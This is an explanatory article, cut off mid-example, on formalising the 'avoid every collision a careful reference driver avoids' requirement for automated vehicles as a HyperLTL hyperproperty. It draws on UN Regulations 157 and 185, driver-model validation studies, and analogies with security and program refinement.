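# Comparative driving requirements as hyperproperties and the limits of proving them

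## What does it mean to require a vehicle to avoid every collision a reference driver avoids?

Some regulators decide whether an automated vehicle is safe enough for public roads by comparing it with a human driver. In its strictest form, this standard requires the vehicle to avoid every collision that a reference driver would have avoided in the same situation. The reference driver is a set of equations that model when a careful person notices a danger and how hard that person then brakes. Checking the requirement means comparing the vehicle's own drive with a hypothetical drive by the reference driver. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. It applies to a set of runs, so no single run can meet or break it alone. Engineers have good methods for proving things about single runs, but it is much less clear how far those methods carry over to comparisons.

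Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling on a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car doing 15 m/s moves from the next lane into the gap ahead, and the automated vehicle runs into the back of it. The collision alone does not show that the vehicle drove badly, because if the car came in two metres ahead, nobody could have braked in time. Under a comparative rule, the vehicle fails only if a careful driver, at the same speed and with the same car cutting in the same way, would have avoided the collision.

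### The test in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the first set of international rules for approving automated driving systems, contains a test of this kind. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Under paragraph 5.1.1, the active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

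The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) treats foreseeability and preventability as independent, and counts a collision as a failure of the system only if it was both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If a collision was foreseeable but nobody could have prevented it, the system should limit the harm. If it was preventable but not reasonably foreseeable, it is used to improve the next version. For collisions that are neither, the carmakers point to insurance. Foreseeability therefore determines which situations the rule covers, and the reference driver is the standard for judging whether a collision in those situations was preventable.

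Annex 3 of the regulation places the boundary at the simulated performance of a "competent and careful human driver". A scenario is everything outside the driver's control in one episode: the road, the starting state and the behaviour of other road users. The annex covers cut-ins, cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, and sudden braking by the car ahead. The assessor puts a driver model in the vehicle's place, keeps the speeds, the gap and the other car's movement the same, and runs the simulation. The scenario counts as unpreventable if the model collides and preventable if it doesn't. The annex offers two driver models as guidance, both of which only brake and never steer. Its drafters expected automated systems to avoid some of the collisions that a human could not.

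Model 1 uses fixed thresholds. Its reaction time starts when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because smaller deviations, within the "wandering zone", are ordinary lane keeping. Risk perception then takes 0.4 s, and another 0.75 s pass before the brakes act. The model brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

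In the motorway example, the two vehicles close at 10 m/s. Model 1 loses 11.5 m of the gap before it starts to brake and another 9.5 m while braking to match the other car's speed. This calculation leaves out the slightly higher deceleration that the annex lists for the phase after the two cars fully overlap. The model therefore avoids the collision if the gap was at least 21 m when the other car left its wandering zone. If the gap was 25 m and the automated vehicle crashed, the collision was preventable and the vehicle broke the rule. At 18 m the model crashes too, so the vehicle did not break the rule.

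The main text of Regulation 157 also gives a fixed formula for cut-ins, and this one is binding. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. The time to collision is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The requirement applies only if the other car is holding a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. The first term is the braking distance at 6 m/s² divided by the closing speed, and the second allows for delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 s. For a car 1.8 m wide that moves sideways at 1 m/s between lanes 3.5 m wide, this corresponds to a gap of 19.6 m when timing starts in model 1, so the formula is a little stricter than the model.

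Model 2 uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1 instead of being either true or false. It first checks whether the other car's sideways motion would bring the two vehicles together. Two measures then grade how short the gap is. The milder one scales the braking from zero to a comfortable 4 m/s², and the critical one raises it from there to a maximum of 6 m/s². The reaction time is again 0.75 s. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which proposed the model, criticized the regulation's earlier models for allowing only two responses, no reaction or full braking. Defensive drivers slow down gently and early to avoid emergencies, and in the paper's simulations such anticipation considerably reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios.

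In the 18 m case, a collision is excusable if the reference driver is model 1 but a breach if it is model 2. Suppose the other car starts from the middle of its lane and moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s. Model 2 responds as soon as the car moves sideways, without waiting for it to leave the wandering zone, so its reaction time begins 0.375 s earlier than model 1's, when the gap is still 21.75 m. It starts braking with 14.25 m left. Even comfortable braking at 4 m/s² needs only about 14.1 m, so model 2 avoids the car that model 1 hits.

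There isn't strong evidence that either model drives like the careful human in the regulation. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both on 38 real near-crashes, all abrupt cut-ins that American volunteers had met while driving cars fitted with cameras and radar. They removed the human driver's evasive braking from the record, held the car at constant speed and let each model take over, while the other car repeated its recorded path. The human drivers had avoided a crash in all 38 events, 24 of which end in a crash if the driver doesn't react.

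Model 1 crashed in three events. It braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median difference of half a second across all 34. In all three crashes the other car moved sideways fast, and Model 1's delay is the same however urgent the situation is. Model 2 never crashed. It braked before the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. At the median, it braked 0.7 s earlier than the human.

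The sample is small and consists of events that somebody noticed, mostly because a driver braked hard. But Olleja and colleagues think the drivers in it were about average or somewhat worse, so the three crashes count more heavily against model 1. A vehicle judged against that model could be excused for collisions that ordinary people avoid. Model 2 may err in the other direction. If it slows for a slight drift that a careful person would ignore, it can avoid a collision when the real cut-in comes, and the assessment then labels that collision preventable even though no human would have prevented it.

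### The careful driver in the rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted requirements for fully automated driving systems in two votes on identical texts. One text is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept one another's approvals. The other is Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition and includes the United States, China and Canada. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

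The new rules give the careful driver a different role from the one in Regulation 157. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft guidance describes the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator for the level of safety. Manufacturers are to explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach (which, judging by its name, looks at how the vehicle itself drives) or a combination, and the draft does not presume that any of these is better. This fits the rest of the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, presenting them to WP.29 in March 2026, explained that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on audited safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case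 (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough).

A manufacturer can therefore still compare its vehicle with a simulated careful driver, scenario by scenario, and offer the result as evidence, but this is only one way to meet the rule. A proof that the vehicle avoids every collision its reference driver avoids would be strong evidence in a safety case under Regulation 185, though the lack of one would not by itself be a violation.

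The new rules, Regulation 185, are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft in its notice of 30 July 2026 to the parties of the 1958 agreement. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. The objection period runs until the end of January 2027 and was still open in early December 2026. UN News said in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, which is incompatible with the notice. The secretary of the responsible working party gave a date of January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), which is consistent with the notice.

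Global Technical Regulation 26 follows a different process. WP.29 can establish it by a vote, but each party must then begin its own national procedure to adopt all or part of the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. A party that finds it cannot adopt the text notifies WP.29 in writing. The guidance on the careful driver is not yet final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for possible adoption at the March 2027 session.

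### Stating the comparison exactly

The per-scenario requirement fits into one line:

*For every scenario s in the agreed range: if the vehicle collides in s, then the reference driver collides in s.*

The vehicle must avoid a collision in every scenario where the reference driver avoids one. The requirement therefore forbids exactly the preventable collisions, meaning those that the reference driver would have avoided in the same scenario.

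Whether a vehicle collides can be determined from a trace, the moment-by-moment record of one complete run of a system. In the motorway example, a trace would list the positions and speeds of both vehicles from the first sideways movement until they match speeds or touch. A collision is a moment in the trace when the vehicle is in contact with another road user or an obstacle. Comparing the vehicle with the reference driver therefore requires at least two traces for each scenario, the vehicle's and the reference driver's.

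The two models of Regulation 157 give exactly one reference trace per scenario, because every parameter has a fixed value. Real drivers vary, and a nondeterministic model can represent this by allowing several runs in the same scenario without assigning them probabilities. For example, the driver may take anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5 s to react, and the model doesn't specify which values are more likely. The line above then becomes ambiguous, because the reference driver may collide on some runs and not on others.

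There are two main ways to establish such a requirement for all scenarios in the range, as opposed to a sample of them. Model checking is an algorithm that decides whether a model satisfies a formula by exhausting the model's behaviour. If gaps come only in whole metres up to 100 and closing speeds only in whole metres per second up to 20, there are 2,000 combinations for a given sideways movement, and a computer can run the vehicle and the reference driver through each. Deductive proof is a derivation from axioms and rules, often with a proof assistant (a program that checks every step), and it covers infinitely many states at once. The boundary of model 1 gives an idea of how this works. For a closing speed v between roughly 2.3 and 25 m/s, and a car that holds its speed and does end up in the way, the arithmetic of the motorway example yields the smallest gap in metres at which the model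 avoids the collision:

*d(v) = v²/15.2 + 1.45v − 0.11*

At v = 10 this is the 21 m found above. A proof that the vehicle stops in time whenever the gap is at least d(v) covers every speed in that interval, including non-integer speeds, without any simulation.

How much a computer can do unaided depends on decidability. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finitely many steps. The 2,000 combinations are an easy case because the algorithm only has to go through the list. If a class is undecidable, no algorithm can answer all of its questions correctly, though a person or a program may still find proofs for particular ones.

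### Every scenario, or fewer collisions on average

When people claim that an automated vehicle is safer than a careful driver, they commonly mean that it has fewer collisions over the same distance. Two scenarios are enough to show that such a vehicle can still have a collision the driver would have avoided.

In scenario A a car cuts in at 18 m, as above. In scenario B an empty flatbed trailer cuts in at 25 m, and the automated vehicle's sensors pick it up late. Over some large distance A occurs 90 times, B occurs 10 times, and nothing else is dangerous. The reference driver is model 1, which crashes in A and avoids the trailer in B. The automated vehicle reacts faster than a person and avoids a collision in every A, but it hits the trailer every time. It has 10 collisions where the reference driver would have had 90. It is nine times as safe on average but fails the per-scenario requirement,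 because the reference driver avoids the collisions in B.

Suppose the vehicle and the reference driver meet the same scenarios equally often. If the vehicle collides only in scenarios where the reference driver also collides, it cannot have more collisions in total, however common or rare each scenario is. But a vehicle that follows more closely than a person, or brakes more abruptly, may cause more dangerous situations, and a comparison that starts at the moment of the cut-in leaves this out. A count of collisions also doesn't measure how severe they are.

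The two claims also need different evidence. Establishing the average requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, or driving until there is enough data. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites estimates that a demonstration at 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles (17.7 billion km), with similar testing repeated whenever the system changes. The per-scenario claim requires no frequencies, which is much of its appeal to anyone who hopes to prove it. But it gives a one-in-a-billion scenario the same weight as an everyday one. A manufacturer could fail because of the trailer even if its vehicle prevented 90 other collisions, and the public would arguably be better off with that vehicle on the road.

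Regulation 157 contains both ideas. The ban in paragraph 5.1.1 applies to "any" foreseeable and preventable collision. Annex 4 defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. If cut-ins by flatbed trailers are reasonably foreseeable, the vehicle in the example poses no unreasonable risk under Annex 4 but breaks paragraph 5.1.1 ten times.

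## Why can the requirement not be judged from the vehicle's own drive?

A complete recording of an automated vehicle's drive isn't enough to judge whether a collision breaks the comparative rule. The verdict also depends on the reference driver's drive, which never took place. In the motorway example with a gap of 18 m, changing the reference driver changed the verdict.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, defined requirements of this kind exactly. They model a system as a non-empty set of infinite traces, one for each way it can run. If a run ends, its last state repeats forever, so a crashed car stays crashed. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in that set. "Never exceed 130 km/h" is a trace property because an inspector can check each trace on its own. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each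 set is the complete behaviour of one allowed system, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty if its own set of traces is one of them.

In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a limit on the mean response time within each run is a trace property, but a limit on the mean over all runs is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Having fewer collisions on average than a careful driver is a hyperproperty for the same reason.

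### Proof that the rule is not a trace property

Let *v* be the trace of an automated vehicle that crashes when a car cuts in at 18 m. In the same scenario, let *r₁* be model 1's trace, which also ends in a crash, and *r₂* be model 2's trace, which doesn't. The pair {*v*, *r₁*} meets the comparative rule and the pair {*v*, *r₂*} breaks it, which proves that the requirement can't be judged from *v* alone.

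Suppose the rule were a trace property, with *P* as its set of allowed traces. Since {*v*, *r₁*} meets the rule, *v* is in *P*. Since {*v*, *r₂*} breaks it, *v* and *r₂* can't both be in *P*, so *r₂* is outside *P*. Now suppose a better automated vehicle is compared with model 2, and it brakes in time and leaves the trace *w*. Neither car crashes, so {*w*, *r₂*} meets the rule and *r₂* must be in *P*. This is a contradiction, so no such set *P* exists.

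The proof works only if the reference driver is part of what the rule judges. If the reference driver is permanently fixed as model 1, the allowed vehicle traces can be defined directly as every trace without a collision, plus every trace with a collision in a scenario where model 1 crashes. This is a trace property of the vehicle alone. The binding cut-in formula in Regulation 157 has this form, since an assessor can apply it to the recorded speeds and distances without simulating a driver. But most reference drivers have no such short formula, so an assessor has to run the reference driver in the same scenario to find out whether a trace is allowed. The definition of the allowed set then contains the comparison only implicitly. Writing the rule as a hyperproperty makes the comparison between the two drives explicit, and the same formula works for any reference driver.

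### HyperLTL

Engineers usually write trace properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), where a trace is a sequence of steps and every basic fact is true or false at each step. For example, the fact coll is true during a collision. X coll means that coll is true at the next step, F coll means that it is true now or at some later step, and G coll means that it is true now and at every later step. The formula *a* U *b* means that *b* is true at some step and *a* is true at every step before it. The symbol ¬ means "not", so G ¬coll describes a drive without a collision.

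True-or-false facts at separate time steps describe a moving car only coarsely. A model might record the situation every 0.1 s and store the gap as a binary number, with one fact per digit. Seven facts cover every whole number of metres from 0 to 127.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL to HyperLTL by giving names to traces. A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers, either ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("there is a trace π"). An LTL formula follows in which each fact carries the name of a trace, so coll_π means that coll is true on trace π. The whole formula is true or false of a set of traces *T*:

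- ∀π. ψ is true if ψ is true for every choice of π from *T*.
- ∃π. ψ is true if ψ is true for at least one choice of π from *T*.
- coll_π is true at a step if coll is among the facts that trace π records at that step.
- X, F, G and U move along all the named traces together, one step at a time.

The traces advance together, so F(coll_π ∧ coll_π') requires both cars to be in contact at the same step (∧ means "and"), while F coll_π ∧ F coll_π' allows them to crash at different steps. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) point out in *Deciding Hyperproperties* that a formula with a single ∀ is ordinary LTL. The additional power therefore comes from naming two or more traces at once.

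### Putting two systems into one model

HyperLTL, as Clarkson and colleagues defined it, draws every trace from one set *T*, but the comparative rule concerns two systems, the automated vehicle and the reference driver. One remedy is to combine them into a product, a single system in which each state pairs a state of one with a state of the other. Clarkson and Schneider suggested this for policies about several systems, but Goudsmid (2021), in *Compositional Model-Checking of Multi-Properties*, considers it unnatural and highly inefficient. If each model has a million states, the product can have a trillion.

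Placing the two models side by side takes only two million states. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) describes how to merge models in this way and add new facts that show which model a trace came from. Here every state of the vehicle's model carries the label av, and every state of the reference driver's model carries ref. No transition leads from one part to the other, so a trace keeps its label throughout. Goudsmid proves that a trace belongs to one of the original systems exactly when its labelled copy belongs to the merged one.

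Both models also need a common description of the scenario. This description, env, is a group of facts that encode the road, the movements of other road users and the starting state, including the car's own initial speed. Because this speed changes during the drive, env has to store the initial value separately and keep it constant along the trace. The other cars follow fixed paths, as in the regulation's simulations, although real drivers would react to the car in front of them.

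### Building the formula

A ban on all collisions needs only one trace, with → for "if … then":

∀π. av_π → G ¬coll_π

This is too strict, since it also covers the car that cuts in two metres ahead. The comparative rule excuses a collision if there is a matching one, which requires a second trace:

∀π ∃π'. (av_π ∧ F coll_π) → F coll_π'

Every vehicle satisfies this version. If the vehicle crashes on π, then π itself can serve as π', and the crash excuses itself. The second trace therefore has to come from the reference driver:

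∀π ∃π'. (av_π ∧ F coll_π) → (ref_π' ∧ F coll_π')

Now a reference crash in any scenario excuses a vehicle crash in any other. If the reference driver fails to avoid a car that cuts in two metres ahead, the vehicle may run into a stationary lorry on an empty road. The last part ties the two drives to the same scenario:

**∀π ∃π'. (av_π ∧ F coll_π) → (ref_π' ∧ G(env_π ↔ env_π') ∧ F coll_π')**

The sign ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value, and env_π ↔ env_π' abbreviates this for every fact in the group. For every drive in which the automated vehicle collides, there must be a drive by the reference driver that has the same surroundings at every step and also ends in a collision. This second drive is called the witness. One witness is enough, even if the reference driver could have reacted differently and avoided the crash. A stricter reading requires every reference drive in the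 scenario to end in a collision.

The label ref must come after the arrow, with the other requirements on the witness. If it came before the arrow, any trace without the label would make the condition false and the implication true, so the vehicle would always pass.

The formula also covers a case that the verbal requirement leaves open. If the reference model has no run for some scenario, perhaps because its designers never considered ice, no witness exists and the vehicle fails the requirement whenever it collides in that scenario. To limit the requirement to foreseeable scenarios, the designers have to leave unforeseeable ones out of the vehicle's model or add "the scenario is foreseeable" to the conditions before the arrow.

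No published work appears to write a driving standard in this form, so the formula is a reconstruction from the usual definitions. The requirement itself is already familiar from a draft of ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, quote a sample objective from the draft, that the system can prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver could prevent. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates the standard's dangerous situations into ordinary temporal logic, which describes one drive at a time.

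Robotics research has come closer to comparing runs. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) uses the example of a robot that must take a shortest path to its goal. One trace is enough to check whether the robot arrived, but checking whether a shorter path was possible requires comparing that trace with the others that reach the goal. *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) applies HyperLTL to the movements of several agents, using facts that record their locations.

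### The same pattern in security and programming

The pattern "for every trace there is another trace" is common in computer security. Noninference is a requirement that people who see only a system's public behaviour should learn nothing about its secret inputs. Clarkson and colleagues write it as

∀π ∃π'. (G λ_π') ∧ π =_L π'

where λ means that a dummy value has replaced all secret inputs, and π =_L π' means that the two traces agree on everything public. An observer who sees the public part of π can't rule out that the secret inputs were only dummies. In both formulas the witness must match the given trace in some respects (the public values, or the surroundings) and have a further feature of its own (dummy inputs, or a crash). The difference is that noninference takes both traces from one system.

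Refinement between programs also compares runs from two programs. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program MIN, which outputs the smaller of two numbers, and a program FLIP, which outputs either of them arbitrarily. MIN refines FLIP because for every run of MIN there is a run of FLIP with the same inputs and outputs. FLIP doesn't refine MIN because it sometimes outputs the larger number. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), which develops a proof system for hyperproperties, handles refinement by combining the two programs into one, much as the labels av and ref combine the two drivers.

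The comparative rule is a one-sided kind of refinement. It requires the witness to match the vehicle's outcome only when the vehicle crashes, so the scenarios in which the vehicle can collide must be a subset of those in which the reference driver can collide. Full refinement would also require a match when the vehicle does not crash. An automated vehicle would then break the rule by avoiding a collision that the reference driver never avoids.

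### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

A trace property is a safety property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. G ¬coll is a safety property because once the cars have touched, no continuation of the trace can satisfy it. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea to sets of traces. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every system that violates it contains a finite set of finite trace beginnings such that any other system with the same beginnings violates it too. An example is the requirement that runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. Two partial runs that agree on the inputs and differ in the outputs show that a system violates it, whatever else the system can do.

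A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if no finite set of beginnings of runs rules it out. One can always continue those runs and add new ones so that the resulting system satisfies the hyperproperty.

The comparative formula is a hyperliveness property, so any finite collection of recordings can be extended to a set that satisfies it. This holds even if the vehicle crashes in one recording and the reference driver avoids the same car in another. For each vehicle run with a crash, we can add a reference run with the same surroundings that also crashes. The original recordings therefore don't refute the formula.

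The formula is not hypersafety either. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system that satisfies a hypersafety requirement still satisfies it when some of its traces are removed. The pair {*v*, *r₁*} satisfies the comparative formula, but without *r₁* the vehicle's crash has no witness, so {*v*} violates it.

This may seem odd for a rule about collisions, which are sudden and irreversible. It happens partly because the definitions allow any new trace, including ones the reference driver can't produce. The equations of model 1 show that it has exactly one run per scenario, so a single simulation without a crash proves that no witness exists. If the reference driver has several possible runs, one crash-free simulation doesn't rule out a crash in the others. Correnson and colleagues explain that refuting a forall-exists formula takes a trace and a proof that no second trace matches it.

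Limiting the length of the scenarios doesn't help. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, distinguishes hypersafety from temporal safety, which concerns only the part of the formula after the quantifiers. If every crash has to occur within the first 300 steps, for example, that part of the comparative formula is a safety property. The whole formula is still hyperliveness, because an unrecorded run could always be the missing witness.

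### Severity, blame and probability

The formula treats all collisions alike. Suppose the automated vehicle doesn't brake at all in the 18 m case. It hits the other car at a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), while model 1, which brakes late, hits it at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). At equal masses, the vehicle's impact has more than twice the energy, but the vehicle still meets the requirement. One fix is to replace coll with several facts, each true if the car has made contact above a certain impact speed, and to require the witness to reach every speed level that the vehicle reaches. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, scores both collisions and the risk of serious injury in its comparison with a reference driver.

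Waymo also compares aggregate results over groups of similar scenarios, because Kusano and colleagues don't consider it practical to outperform the reference driver in every variation. HyperLTL can't express such a comparison because it has no way to count or average over traces.

The formula also leaves out blame. Paragraph 5.1.1 of Regulation 157 concerns collisions that the system causes, whereas coll is true of any contact. Suppose another driver runs a red light and hits the automated vehicle from the side. If the reference driver would have set off half a second later and escaped, the formula counts the collision against the vehicle, even though a court might well decide that the vehicle didn't cause it. A fact such as "the vehicle caused this collision" is easy to add, but someone has to define causation precisely enough to compute it.

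The quantifier ∃ also doesn't account for how likely the witness is. If the reference driver takes between 0.7 and 1.5 s to react and crashes only at 1.5 s, that run is enough to excuse the vehicle, even if hardly any careful driver is so slow. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead uses simulations to estimate the likelihood that a skilled and attentive driver can't avoid the collision. This distinguishes a scenario in which 1% of such drivers crash from one in which 99% do, whereas the comparative formula gives the same result for both. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work when they introduced HyperLTL.

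### Collisions at different times

F coll_π' is true if the reference driver crashes at any point in the scenario. Suppose the automated vehicle hits the car that cuts in after 1.8 s, while the reference driver avoids that car but runs into a fallen load 40 s later. The surroundings are the same on both traces and both drives contain a crash, so the automated vehicle's crash does not violate the requirement, even though the reference driver would have prevented it.

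A correction that requires the reference driver to crash no later than the vehicle would be unfair to the vehicle, because braking can delay a crash without preventing it. In the 18 m case, a vehicle that doesn't brake hits the other car after 1.80 s, while model 1 brakes and hits it after about 1.88 s. With steps of 0.1 s, the crashes fall on steps 18 and 19, so the vehicle would fail even though model 1 couldn't avoid the collision either.

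The formula therefore needs a grace period of *k* steps. Let F_k coll mean that coll is true now or within the next *k* steps, which LTL can express by combining coll, X coll, XX coll and so on with "or". The corrected requirement is:

**∀π ∃π'. (av_π ∧ F coll_π) → (ref_π' ∧ G(env_π ↔ env_π') ∧ (¬coll_π U F_k coll_π'))**

The new last part is true exactly when the reference driver crashes at most *k* steps after the vehicle's first contact, so the fallen load 400 steps later no longer excuses the vehicle's contact.

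The right *k* depends on how long braking can delay a crash. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the delay is greatest for a gap just under 21 m, where a car that doesn't brake makes contact after 2.10 s and model 1 after 2.77 s. Seven steps cover this 0.67 s difference. At 20 m/s the greatest delay is about 1.3 s, so a single *k* for all scenarios has to be large enough for the fastest and is therefore larger than the slower ones need.

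Counting steps also works only if a step lasts equally long in both models. If the vehicle's software runs in steps of 0.01 s and the driver model in steps of 0.1 s, HyperLTL compares states from different times. In the logic that Correnson and colleagues use, a formula can specify the points at which to compare two traces, and one point every 0.1 s would line them up again.

Even the corrected formula accepts a reference crash that happens much too early. If the reference driver hits the first of two obstacles, and the vehicle avoids that one but hits the second, the vehicle passes. Yet nobody knows how the reference driver would have handled the second. Regulation 157 mostly avoids this problem by testing one cut-in, cut-out or braking manoeuvre at a time. For longer drives, an assessor would have to split the recording into separate conflicts and restart the reference driver at the start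 of each.

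## Which comparison is meant when the reference driver could react in more than one way?

The comparative formula permits a vehicle to collide if at least one run of the reference driver also ends in a collision. Each driver model in Regulation 157 has exactly one run per scenario, so for these models "at least one run" and "every run" mean the same thing. If a driver model allows several reactions, the two requirements differ, and a vehicle can meet the "at least one run" requirement while breaking the "every run" requirement.

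### Why a single reaction is a modelling choice

Model 1 brakes no sooner than 1.15 s after the other car leaves its wandering zone, but real drivers vary more. Olleja and colleagues studied 38 near-crashes, in which model 1 had three collisions that the human drivers avoided. They also measured where the other car was when braking began. For 63% of the human drivers, it was still entirely in its own lane, and the rest braked later. The other car's median position was 0.23 m short of the lane marking when the human drivers braked, 0.30 m short when model 2 braked and 0.24 m past it when model 1 braked.

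Model 2 looks almost human by this measure, although it usually braked earlier. Olleja and colleagues suggest that it was responding to small sideways movements well before the lane change. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

Model 1 didn't brake in four events in which the human drivers had braked. In three of them, the time to collision was still above the model's 2 s threshold when its reaction time had passed, and then grew because the other car accelerated. In the fourth, the simulated car was already overtaking the other one. None of the four ended in a crash.

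The sample probably understates how much human reactions vary. The 38 events come from a pool of 685, and the selection excluded drivers who steered instead of braking and events involving distraction. A careful driver might well steer, which neither model can do.

Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, distinguishes models of one driver, which have fixed parameters, from models of a population, whose parameters follow a distribution. Reaction time depends on how surprising and urgent an event is and on where the driver is looking, and even a very attentive driver has to look around. A single reaction time leaves out these factors, but it gives every scenario a definite verdict, which is convenient for an approval test.

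A nondeterministic model with reaction times from, say, 0.75 to 1.5 s is closer to the evidence, but it makes the requirement ambiguous.

### The lenient and the strict reading

For a scenario *e*, let A(*e*) be the set of possible runs of the automated vehicle and R(*e*) the set of possible runs of the reference driver. A(*e*) may also contain several runs, for example because sensor noise changes when the vehicle detects the other car.

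Under the lenient reading, the reference driver avoids a collision only if all of its runs do:

*For every scenario e: if every run in R(e) avoids a collision, then every run in A(e) avoids one.*

Equivalently, if some run in A(*e*) collides, then some run in R(*e*) collides. This is the forall-exists formula of the previous section.

Under the strict reading, one successful run is enough:

*For every scenario e: if some run in R(e) avoids a collision, then every run in A(e) avoids one.*

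Equivalently, if a run in A(*e*) collides, then every run in R(*e*) collides. Both quantifiers are now "for all":

**∀π ∀π'. (av_π ∧ F coll_π ∧ ref_π' ∧ G(env_π ↔ env_π')) → F coll_π'**

The label ref and the condition of matching surroundings now come before the arrow, where they limit the comparison to reference runs in matching surroundings. If they came after it, a single collision by the vehicle would make the formula false, because π' also ranges over the vehicle's own traces, which don't have the label ref.

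In English, saying that the driver "would have avoided" a collision suggests the lenient reading, while "could have avoided" suggests the strict one. The wording of official texts is closer to "could". Regulation 157 bans "preventable" collisions, and the draft of ISO 34502 refers to accidents that a driver model could prevent. This is weak evidence of what the drafters intended, because the two readings are equivalent for a model with one run per scenario.

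If R(*e*) contains exactly one run *r*, then "every run in R(*e*) avoids a collision" and "some run in R(*e*) avoids a collision" both mean that *r* avoids one, so the two requirements are identical. They are also identical if R(*e*) contains many runs with the same outcome. The readings differ only in mixed scenarios, where the reference driver collides on some runs and not on others. In those scenarios, the lenient reading requires nothing of the vehicle, while the strict reading requires that it never collide. If the reference driver has at least one run in every scenario, a vehicle that meets the strict requirement also meets the lenient one, because if every run avoids a collision then some run does.

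### The same ambiguity in software

Software engineers face this choice when they compare a new version of a program with an old one, mainly if the programs are nondeterministic. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) call one deterministic program more correct than another if it correctly handles every input the other does. They refer to a separate definition for nondeterministic programs. The per-scenario requirement for vehicles has the same form as the deterministic definition.

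*Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) compares two versions of a program by their assertions, which are conditions that must hold at certain points in the program. It reports an error if, for the same input, some run of the old version passes and some run of the new version fails. If the old version is the reference driver and a failed assertion is a collision, this is the strict reading. An earlier definition in *Underspecified Harnesses and Interleaved Bugs* (Joshi, Lahiri and Lal, 2012) reports an error only if every run of the old version passes, which is the lenient reading.

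The two definitions give different results when the old program makes an arbitrary choice and fails only if it comes out one way, while the new program always fails. The new program's failure counts as an error under the strict definition but not under the lenient one, because the old program might have failed too. Lahiri and colleagues adopted the strict definition partly because it is easier to check.

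They also suggest removing the ambiguity by giving both programs the same sequence of arbitrary choices as an input. For driving, this would mean making the reaction time part of the scenario, so that "a gap of 17 m and a reaction time of 0.9 s" is one scenario and "a gap of 17 m and a reaction time of 1.4 s" is another. The reference driver then has one run in each. But the vehicle doesn't use the human's reaction time and behaves the same way in both, so it must avoid the collision at 17 m if the reference driver would avoid it with at least one reaction time in the range, which is the strict reading again. An assessor who simulates the driver model with a hundred different reaction times and treats each simulation as a separate test has also chosen the strict reading, perhaps without noticing.

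The method makes more sense for conditions that affect both drives. If the model doesn't specify how slippery the road is, slipperiness belongs in the scenario. Otherwise, the assessor might compare a vehicle on ice with the reference driver on dry asphalt.

### A worked example

Take the motorway cut-in again, with a closing speed of 10 m/s. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that full braking at 7.6 m/s² starts at once after a delay of τ seconds. This leaves out the 0.6 s over which model 1 builds up its braking, so the gaps are about 3 m shorter than in the earlier calculation. The car loses 10τ metres of the gap during the delay and 10²/(2 × 7.6) = 6.58 m while braking, so

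*needed gap = 10τ + 6.58 m.*

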